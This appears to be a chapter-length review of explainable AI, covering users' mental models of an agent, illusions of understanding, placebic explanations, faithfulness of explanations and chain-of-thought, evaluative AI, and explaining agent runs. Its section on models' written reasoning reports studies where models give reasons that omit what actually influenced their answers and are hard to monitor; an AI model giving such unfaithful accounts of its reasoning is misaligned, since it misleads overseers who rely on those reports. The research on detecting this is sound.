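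People who only have to accept or reject a system's advice may need to know less about how it works and more about when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants repeatedly decide whether to follow a simulated system's recommendations, with feedback that let them learn where it made mistakes. The researchers varied the complexity of the rule describing the errors, how reliably the system erred when that rule applied, and the number of features in each case. Participants worked better with systems whose errors were consistent and simple to describe. People could therefore do better with a slightly less accurate system if its errors were predictable.

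Bansal's participants did an artificial task and saw many similar cases with immediate feedback. The server's user may not discover for months, or ever, that the agent moved the wrong file. The user will therefore probably have a worse model of the agent's errors than the participants had of their system's, even if the errors are equally regular.

With language models, people also have to generalise from one kind of task to another. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of how seeing one of a system's answers changed what people expected of its other answers. These expectations changed in consistent ways, but they often didn't match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers to some questions had led people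 to expect too much on others. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which also gives people fewer chances to correct such expectations.

### When the system changes

An update to an AI system can make a user's correct mental model wrong. Bansal and colleagues showed in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, that an update can make a system more accurate and still make the person and the system perform worse together. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

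Suppose the server agent handles 80 of 100 tasks correctly. The user has learned which 20 it gets wrong and checks only those, correcting every mistake, so all 100 end up correct. An update raises the agent's own score to 90. It now gets 18 of those 20 tasks right but only 72 of the 80 it used to handle correctly, which gives a compatibility of 72/80, or .90. If the user keeps checking only the same 20 tasks, the user misses the eight new mistakes and only 92 tasks end up correct, even though the agent has improved.

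Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates, and proposed penalising new errors during training. This helps only if developers know which earlier successes users have come to rely on. That is harder to know for an agent that does thousands of different things than for a classifier.

The notion of a mental model still applies in this case, but the repair has to come before the system surprises the user. Telling users only that the new version is more accurate would not change their model and could even discourage checking. It would be more useful to tell them which tasks need checking now that didn't before. Norman's remark about forgetting suggests that one notice may not be enough, because people may return to old habits after a break.

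### When the errors have no pattern

Some errors may follow no pattern that a person can learn. If the server agent misreads one folder name in 200, and nothing about the name predicts which one, explaining a past mistake will not help the user anticipate the next. People may still look for a pattern. Experiments on learning have found that trying to explain observations can lead people to ignore exceptions and overgeneralise. A user who has seen two mistakes with long folder names might then check only long names and miss most later mistakes.

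The user can still form a correct model of the system's limits by learning that the agent misreads about one name in 200 and that nobody can tell which. The workaround is to check every name before an irreversible step. Like calculator users' habit of always pressing "clear", this works without any understanding of the cause. But pressing a button takes a second, while checking an agent's work may take as long as doing it. Changing the system, for example by having a separate program compare the names, would probably help more here than improving the explanation.

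### When a repair fixes only one act

A repair can also meet the standard of model reconciliation and still leave a serious misconception in place. Suppose the server's user believes the agent can tell which files people still need, when it only checks whether a job is using a file. The agent explains that it moved the backups because the temporary files were in use. This makes the plan the best one in the user's model, so the explanation counts as complete. The user may take it as further evidence that the agent knows which files people need.

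A week later, the user leaves the only copy of an unfinished report in the temporary folder. No job is using the report. The user expects the agent to leave it alone, but the agent deletes it.

The method worked as its designers intended. The misconception didn't affect the choice between the temporary files and the backups, so no explanation of that choice had to correct it. Chakraborti and colleagues count it as an advantage that an explanation can leave out differences that don't affect the plan, and compare this to a doctor who explains less to patients than to colleagues. A monotonic explanation wouldn't have helped either, because it protects only the user's understanding of this one plan.

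Chandra and colleagues' formula partly addresses this because it can give weight to later events as well as the present one. An explainer that considered next week's tasks might add that the agent checks only for running jobs. But it would need a reason to suspect that the user believes otherwise, and the question about the backups doesn't provide one.

Examples of failure could also help. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a system's mistakes let a user reject some of the hypotheses about how it works that may fit the cases it got right. If the user had seen the agent delete another person's unfinished work, they would have found it hard to keep believing that it knew what people needed.

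The agent could also test the user's mental model before relying on it, for example by asking what the user expects the agent to do with a file that nobody has opened for a week but someone still needs. Asking whether the user understood why the agent moved the backups would not reveal the problem, because the user did understand that.

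## Feeling that one understands, and understanding

The server's user lost an unfinished report because a good explanation of one decision made them feel that they understood the agent. This points to a serious objection to using human explanation as the standard for machines. The theories about contrast, selection and conversation largely describe which explanations people ask for, give and accept. But people also accept explanations that are false or empty, and often believe they understand something when they don't. A machine could therefore follow these theories when it explains itself and still leave its users wrongly satisfied that they understand it.

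### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than they had at first.

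Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied the illusion in 48 children from each of three school years. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that scientists may be prone to the illusion too.

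One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The server's user can write orders that the agent carries out, and may mistake this skill for knowledge of how the agent chooses files. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, which is that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI system about.

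Shallow knowledge is often good enough. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, points out that people have rough frameworks of how things work and can rely on others who know more. A person can close a coat without knowing how the zipper works. The illusion of understanding matters when a person has to predict or correct what a system does, as someone overseeing an agent must.

The fall in ratings may also exaggerate the illusion. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 327 people rate their understanding of six devices twice. Between the two ratings, some people explained one device and others copied out a description of a room. Those who copied also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as those who explained, so some of the fall comes from being asked twice.

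Explaining one device also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood devices they hadn't explained. In another experiment, with 264 people, the effect carried over between subjects as different as zippers, snow and immigration. People who fail to explain something seem to become more modest about their knowledge in general, which is different from discovering a particular gap in it.

### Wrong reasons for one's own choices

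Reason explanations cite what a person had in mind, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people are often wrong about their own reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

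In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorisation raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

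People can also credit a cause that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without the passage predicted almost the same effect.

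Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. Their reports are therefore correct when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong when it seems implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review as selective and argues that participants may have responded to what the experiments seemed to demand of them. The studies show that people can be confidently wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in everyday life.

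Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they may learn to give reasons that sound right whether or not those reasons influenced the result. This possibility weakens the case for having machines copy human reason explanations.

### Reasons that say nothing

An explanation can also succeed without containing any information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

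| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty: "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Real: "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

When the favour was small, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues thought that people granted small requests out of habit if they came with a reason. When the favour was large, an empty reason worked no better than giving none, presumably because people thought about what they had heard.

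Each of the small-favour groups had only about 15 people. The statistics blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) notes that researchers have cited the study more than 1,500 times, often without scepticism. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports a partial replication in which people complied less with some reasons than with others, which suggests that they do pay some attention to content.

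In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten received no explanations, and another received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third was told that the app calculated calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and how certain it was.

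| Explanation | Chose the salad | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people who received empty explanations agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable, compared with nine of the ten who received real ones.

The groups were small, and Eiband and colleagues did no statistical tests. The empty explanations also had some content. According to one, the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to this claim, and not just to the word "because". The study is a good reason to compare real explanations with empty ones in larger experiments, as Eiband and colleagues recommend. Comparing real explanations only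 with no explanation can't show whether the content helped.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Researchers often confuse the two properties, but an explanation can have one without the other.

Suppose the server agent first rules out any files that a job is using, then moves whichever remaining folder comes last in its list. It never checks how old a folder is or how many files it contains. The agent could give any of these explanations for moving the backups:

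| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "A running job was using the temporary files." | "The backups came last in the list." |
| **Unfaithful** | "Nobody had opened the backups for a year." | "The folder contained an odd number of files." |

The two unfaithful explanations may state true facts about the backups, but those facts didn't influence the choice. A user can judge which explanations are plausible, but can't tell which are faithful without already knowing how the agent works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements should play no part in testing faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who uses a program's prediction that someone will reoffend. If the judge assumes that a plausible explanation describes the program's real reasoning, an unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

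In practice, plausibility and faithfulness may still go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several language models and found that those whose explanations GPT-4o rated more plausible also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and a tendency across models doesn't show that any particular plausible explanation is faithful.

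Jacovi and Goldberg think that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Grading faithfulness this way suits human explanations, which usually cite only one or two causes and would fail any strict test of completeness.

### What a model's written reasoning tells its readers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it is usually plausible. Researchers test whether it is faithful by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer.

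One method is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake in its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

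Another method is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause, as the shoppers did when they didn't mention position. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes such a test on three models trained to reason at length before answering. These models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but the test used only one set of questions and only hints about what the user believed.

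Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in responses to ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better but were not entirely faithful.

Work from 2026 doesn't support a single verdict on written reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. It also describes models that appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they leave out key factors, a problem that varies sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how openly available models' written reasoning can diverge from their final answers, which matters for users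 who see only the answer. In a comparison of loan and job applications, Arcuschin and colleagues likewise found influential factors that models rarely cited.

Even when the text does influence the result, people may misread how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences a model relied on. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. In their definition, sentence s_c influences a later sentence s_t if

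M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1) without s_c)

where q is the question, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. They set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so that chance could not cause the difference.

The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving 15 simple maths problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

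On average, participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 25 per cent. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and people who took longer over a question did no better. How well participants expected to do was not significantly related to their scores. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right for only 40 per cent of those questions (the abstract gives 42).

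Scores differed greatly between the models. People scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts, clearly better than chance, but 21 per cent on Qwen's, which is worse than chance. The problem may therefore depend partly on how the model writes.

In one example from the test, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. But the original question also gave the length, so removing that sentence changed nothing. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model started to write something else.

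This problem resembles that of the two jobs using the same temporary files. If the model needed only one of the two statements of the length, each would have a responsibility of 1/2 by Chockler and Halpern's formula, but by Levy and colleagues' test, the earlier sentence has no influence. Their participants may have understood the arithmetic, but they couldn't predict how the model would behave if its text changed, which anyone using the text to monitor an agent needs to know.

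### Can the theories survive the objection?

One reply is that the theories can determine an explanation's form while tests on the system determine its content. We can't tell from a foil or common ground whether the agent checked for running jobs. Grice's maxim of quality and Hilton's model already require this division between form and content.

Researchers can test an explanation's content by erasure, which means removing the parts of the input identified as important and checking whether the decision changes. Removing the unimportant parts should leave the decision the same. Such tests, like those with hints, find unfaithful explanations. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one counter-example shows that a method isn't always faithful, while confirming that it is could require testing a huge number of inputs. Testing the causes given in an explanation also won't reveal the ones left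 out.

An explanation that passes the test may not please its readers either. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used a program that classified images. They significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, even though they had seen how often it was right. A user who learns that the agent chose the backups because they came last in a list might similarly trust it too little. So there is good evidence that checks can catch false content, but less evidence that people will make good use of the content that remains.

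**Testing predictions.** Another reply is to judge an explanation by what people can predict after receiving it. In forward simulation, people see an input and the explanation, then predict what the model decided. Levy and colleagues' participants couldn't tell how well they would do, which is a strong reason to test people's predictions rather than ask them how well they understand. This test would probably also expose the empty explanations in the nutrition app, because knowing that the algorithm needs someone's weight doesn't help anyone predict which lunch it will recommend.

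However, success in using a system doesn't show that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. Someone who noticed the pattern could also do well at forward simulation. In a harder test, people would see explanations for some cases and then predict new ones without explanations. Prediction tests measure what people have learned, so designers still need separate tests of faithfulness.

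**Asking people to explain first.** The experiments on explanatory depth directly support the reply that people become less overconfident when they have to explain something themselves, but the effect depends on what they explain. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Kling quotes a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people who explained in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their political views. Listing reasons for preferring the policy had neither effect. A user should therefore try to explain how the agent decides what to delete, rather than why they trust it.

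If the server's user had tried this before leaving the report in the temporary folder, they might have realised that they didn't know how the agent could tell which files people still need. But these experiments concerned devices, natural events and policies, not AI agents, and becoming less confident wouldn't have taught the user how the agent decides. The user might also have confidently written that the agent checks when someone last opened a file, and only the agent's behaviour, or a faithful account of it, could have corrected that.

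## Which explanation formats the theories favour, and how they performed

A faithful account of how the server agent chooses files could take many forms, such as a rule, a list of typical mistakes or the story of one afternoon's work. This table sets out what the theories imply about eight formats, assuming each explanation is faithful. The verdicts are inferences, because the theories are mostly about people.

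| Format | Contrast | Selection | Conversation | Sensemaking | Mental-model repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Against: no foil | Mixed: a short list selects, a long one doesn't | Against: everyone gets the same list | Mixed: an odd weight can raise doubts | Against: one case, no general pattern |
| Highlighted regions | Against: no foil | For: point to a few parts | Against: unclear what the system saw there | Mixed: can expose an error or inspire a false story | Against: one case only |
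| Similar examples | For, if some had the other outcome | Against: the reader has to pick out what mattered | Mixed: clear to people who know such cases | For: familiar cases suggest a frame | Mixed: can teach a right or a wrong pattern |
| Rules | Mixed: need the foil's rule too | Mixed: depends on length | Mixed: depends on the reader's vocabulary | Mixed: easy to compare with data, but may hide exceptions | For: apply to new cases |
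| Counterfactuals | For, if the foil is the asker's | For: name one change | For: answer "what can I do?" | Against: little to build a frame with | Against: correct one expectation |
| Overviews of strengths and failures | Against: not about one event | Against: include constant conditions | Mixed: useful beforehand, off the point afterwards | For: give reasons to doubt a result | For: correct expectations about new cases |
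| Evidence for and against several hypotheses | For: compares any two options | Against: more than people usually cite | For: the person chooses the subject | For: helps to compare frames | Mixed: teaches more about the task than the system |
| Narratives of an agent's run | Mixed: need the rejected options | For: pick a few steps out of many | For: plain language, open to questions | Mixed: coherent even when wrong | Mixed: one run, unless they show failures |

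Most of the disagreements arise because the theories address different needs. Theories of contrast, selection and conversation describe what makes a good answer to a question about one event, while theories of sensemaking and mental-model repair describe what helps a person notice errors and predict new cases.

A loan applicant given the counterfactual explanation that another $200 of income would have got her approved has a short answer to her own question, but she learns little else about the bank's model.

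The opposite is true of overviews. A warning that the agent deletes any file no job is using, even if somebody needs it, would have saved the user's report. But it doesn't explain why the agent moved the backups, and selection would leave it out because the condition it describes never changes.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* gives some support for overviews. In two experiments, experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. Explaining the system's overall logic at the start helped them judge their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

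### Decisions with and without explanations

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make better use of a model when it is simple enough to show in full. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the model calculated a price, while others saw only the result.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped them, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. Mental-model theories suggest the opposite, since someone who can predict a model's output should be well placed to notice its mistakes. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the apartment itself.

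In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. The system's recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards the New XAI* that explanations can therefore make people more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

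This makes results depend heavily on the system's error rate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept whatever the system recommends. Over 100 decisions with a system that is right 80 times, people gain eight correct decisions and lose two. With a system that is right 50 times, they gain five and lose five. The explanation seems useful only with the first system, although it doesn't help people spot errors in either case.

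Better writing doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Decisions were no more accurate on average, and persuasive explanations slowed them down. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit over advice alone from feature-based explanations, example-based ones or both together.

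*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis covered here, combines results from 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier one by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022. In a comparison with 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without help. But most of this benefit may come from the advice itself. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice produced only a small further gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

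The type of explanation made no significant difference. This is evidence against the prediction that counterfactuals, being contrastive and selective, should do better than feature weights. The evidence is not decisive, because the studies varied widely and covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Some counterfactuals may also have used a foil that people didn't have in mind.

### When checking is easy

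Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

c < p × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the probability that the system is wrong, and L is the loss if nobody notices. If the server agent misreads one folder name in 200 and each mistake costs ten hours of work, checking a name is worthwhile if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation can help by reducing c.

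Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the system's answer easy to check. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. People who ignore explanations may therefore be making a reasonable choice about how to use their time.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. For example, anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by looking for places where it crosses a wall. But a loan officer can't use a list of feature weights to check a model's prediction, because knowing that income counted heavily doesn't show whether the applicant would repay.

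This argument adds a criterion that is missing from the table, which is whether an explanation gives listeners a way to find out if the decision was right. An explanation could have the right foil, cite the right cause and suit the listener perfectly without doing this.

Research on fact-checking gives some support for explanations that make verification easy. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts contributed to an AI system's verdict or certainty. People followed wrong advice no more often with these explanations than with no explanation.

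In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64 per cent of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants still followed wrong advice 36 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for right advice. *Show me the evidence* may describe the same experiment, so the two works shouldn't count as independent support. It warns that passages taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and that people may find the missing context harder to detect in longer documents.

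### Evidence for the person's own hypotheses

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He argues that most explainable AI behaves like a friend who always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. He argues that it should behave more like a friend who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it.

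The proposal partly revises Miller's earlier emphasis on contrast. A contrastive explanation of a recommendation gives reasons why the system's choice is better than the alternatives. He considers this a form of persuasion because it leaves out the drawbacks of that choice and doesn't compare the rejected alternatives with each other. His new approach keeps contrast but lets the person decide which options to compare.

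Miller builds on the data-frame theory and Peirce's account of abduction, and points out that someone using a decision aid has two things to explain. A doctor, for example, wants to know what is causing a patient's symptoms and why the program suggested a particular disease. The usual explanations address the second question, but the doctor's job is to answer the first. Evidence about each disease helps the doctor compare possible frames for the patient's condition.

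In his example, a program for skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at another diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

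Miller also cites research by Jenny Rudolph on trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept all the options open did not do much better. Trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This supports letting people start from their own hypothesis, provided they also see the evidence against it.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller intends his approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore and are responsible for the result.

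#### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, calculate how strongly a feature x supports a hypothesis h:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

This "weight of evidence" is positive if the feature is more common when h is true and negative if it is less common. Suppose 60 per cent of low-priced houses are in a poor location, compared with 15 per cent of other houses. A poor location then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of a low price. If 20 per cent of low-priced houses and 40 per cent of others have a good kitchen, a good kitchen has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the two features are independent, the weights add up to log 2, which doubles the odds of a low price. A buyer can see both weights and ignore the one for the kitchen if they think it doesn't matter.

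In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They divided 100 points among the three options according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% | .29 |
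| The evidence for that answer, but not the answer | 59% | 54% | .30 |
| The evidence for all three prices, but no answer | 76% | 53% | .27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. People who saw evidence for all three prices had significantly better scores and took about as long as the others. They also agreed with right predictions about 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with gaps of about 8 and 5 points in the other groups.

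The evidence could still mislead people. For one house, all of it supported a medium price, but the correct answer was high. In a smaller follow-up study, where people explained their choices, every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less encouraging result. Its 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Participants were paid more for more accurate estimates.

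| Help | Brier score | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | .200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | .173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | .185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | .201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | .230 | 52 seconds |

The scores did not differ significantly, so the low ranking of the last group, which represented Miller's proposal, could be due to chance. All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the other two. Of the 91 people who had to press buttons to see the evidence, 57 opened all of it every time. Their doing so can't fully explain the result, since evidence that was always visible didn't significantly improve decisions either.

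Task design may account for much of the difference between the studies. Kornowicz asked a question with only two answers, so evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one. Separate evidence for each hypothesis adds little in that case. The income model was also right about three quarters of the time, compared with only half for the house-price model, so hiding its recommendation withheld more useful information.

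In the income study, participants without AI help mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics when they described their decisions, compared with averages of 1.6 to 2.0 for those with help. The participants with help may have left some of the thinking to the system, although people's accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate.

Neither experiment tested experts, for whom Miller mainly intended his approach. Both experiments also gave participants a fixed list of hypotheses. A tool that considered only the explanations the peacekeepers in Kosovo had already thought of would never have pointed them to the mothers.

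### Explaining an agent's run

For a classifier, an explanation usually concerns one result, y = f(x), where x is the input. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe an agent's run as a sequence instead:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

At each step t, the agent has an internal state s, takes an action a and receives an observation o, such as the output of a command. Each observation affects the agent's next action, so a mistake can cause harm many steps later.

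Suppose the server agent reads the list of running jobs at step 3. At step 10, a new job starts using the temporary files. At step 15, the agent deletes them because its list marks them as idle. Feature weights for step 15 could correctly show that this entry mattered most, but not that it was out of date or that the agent should have read the list again.

Chaduvula and colleagues studied agents handling airline customer service and finding information on the web. The language model GPT-5 read the log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked any of six faults, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the situation. In the airline tasks, agents lost track in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for runs without it.

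These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With six faults and so few runs, a difference of this size needs confirmation. The comparison is even weaker for the web tasks, because only two of those runs succeeded. The agents used models from 2025, so newer agents may fail in other ways.

The researchers then trained a simple program to predict success from the six faults and applied SHAP to it. SHAP showed which faults mattered most to the predictions overall, but not where any particular run went wrong. This gives their argument some support, but they calculated the weights for the simple program rather than for the agent's choices, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well feature weights explain an agent's steps.

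#### Turning a log into an explanation

An activity log contains the sequence, but few users want to read hundreds of lines. A language model can summarise it, though the summary may leave out or invent steps. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, add a stage in between. Their method divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether the log contains evidence for this. For the requirement that no job is using a file, the possibilities are:

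| The agent acts as if no job is using the file | The log contains evidence of this | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The action has support |
| Yes | No | The agent is acting without support |
| No | Yes | The agent has overlooked evidence |
| No | No | The question is still open |

The full method has eight combinations because it distinguishes evidence in the agent's own text from evidence returned by its tools. A language model extracts these details with references to the log, and a program rejects references that don't qualify. This produces a structured report, which the model uses to write a short narrative.

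Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 runs in which agents answered questions, and human raters evaluated explanations of 32 of them. The raters accepted all 32 of the full method's narratives as at least partly faithful to the log, but rejected 12 of 23 summaries that a model had written directly from the log. When a model filled in the structured report in one go, it reproduced 6 per cent of the requirements correctly by a strict standard, compared with 82 per cent for the full method. The intermediate checks therefore seem to matter more than the layout of the report.

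The second row of the table would be especially useful to the server's user. A report that the agent had deleted a file without evidence that this was safe could give the user a reason to question their frame. Selection theory would also favour mentioning the missing evidence, as long as most steps have support.

The method checks explanations against the log, not against the cause of the behaviour. An agent could read the list of jobs and then choose the backups for some unrelated reason, and the log would still appear to support its choice. The log may also omit something that influenced the agent.

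Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, apply Miller's earlier theory more directly. Their robot inspects computer parts with a person and compares its runs by cost, duration and number of tasks. A program finds the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of past values and marks anything outside it as atypical. A language model then explains how two runs differ and can shorten the explanation on request.

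The resulting explanations are contrastive, selective and interactive, as the theory recommends. They were shorter and more readable than those of an earlier method and kept most of the meaning. But the researchers scored only the texts and didn't test what readers could do with them. Vineis and colleagues measured ratings, so their study also doesn't show whether the narratives would help a user stop a harmful action.

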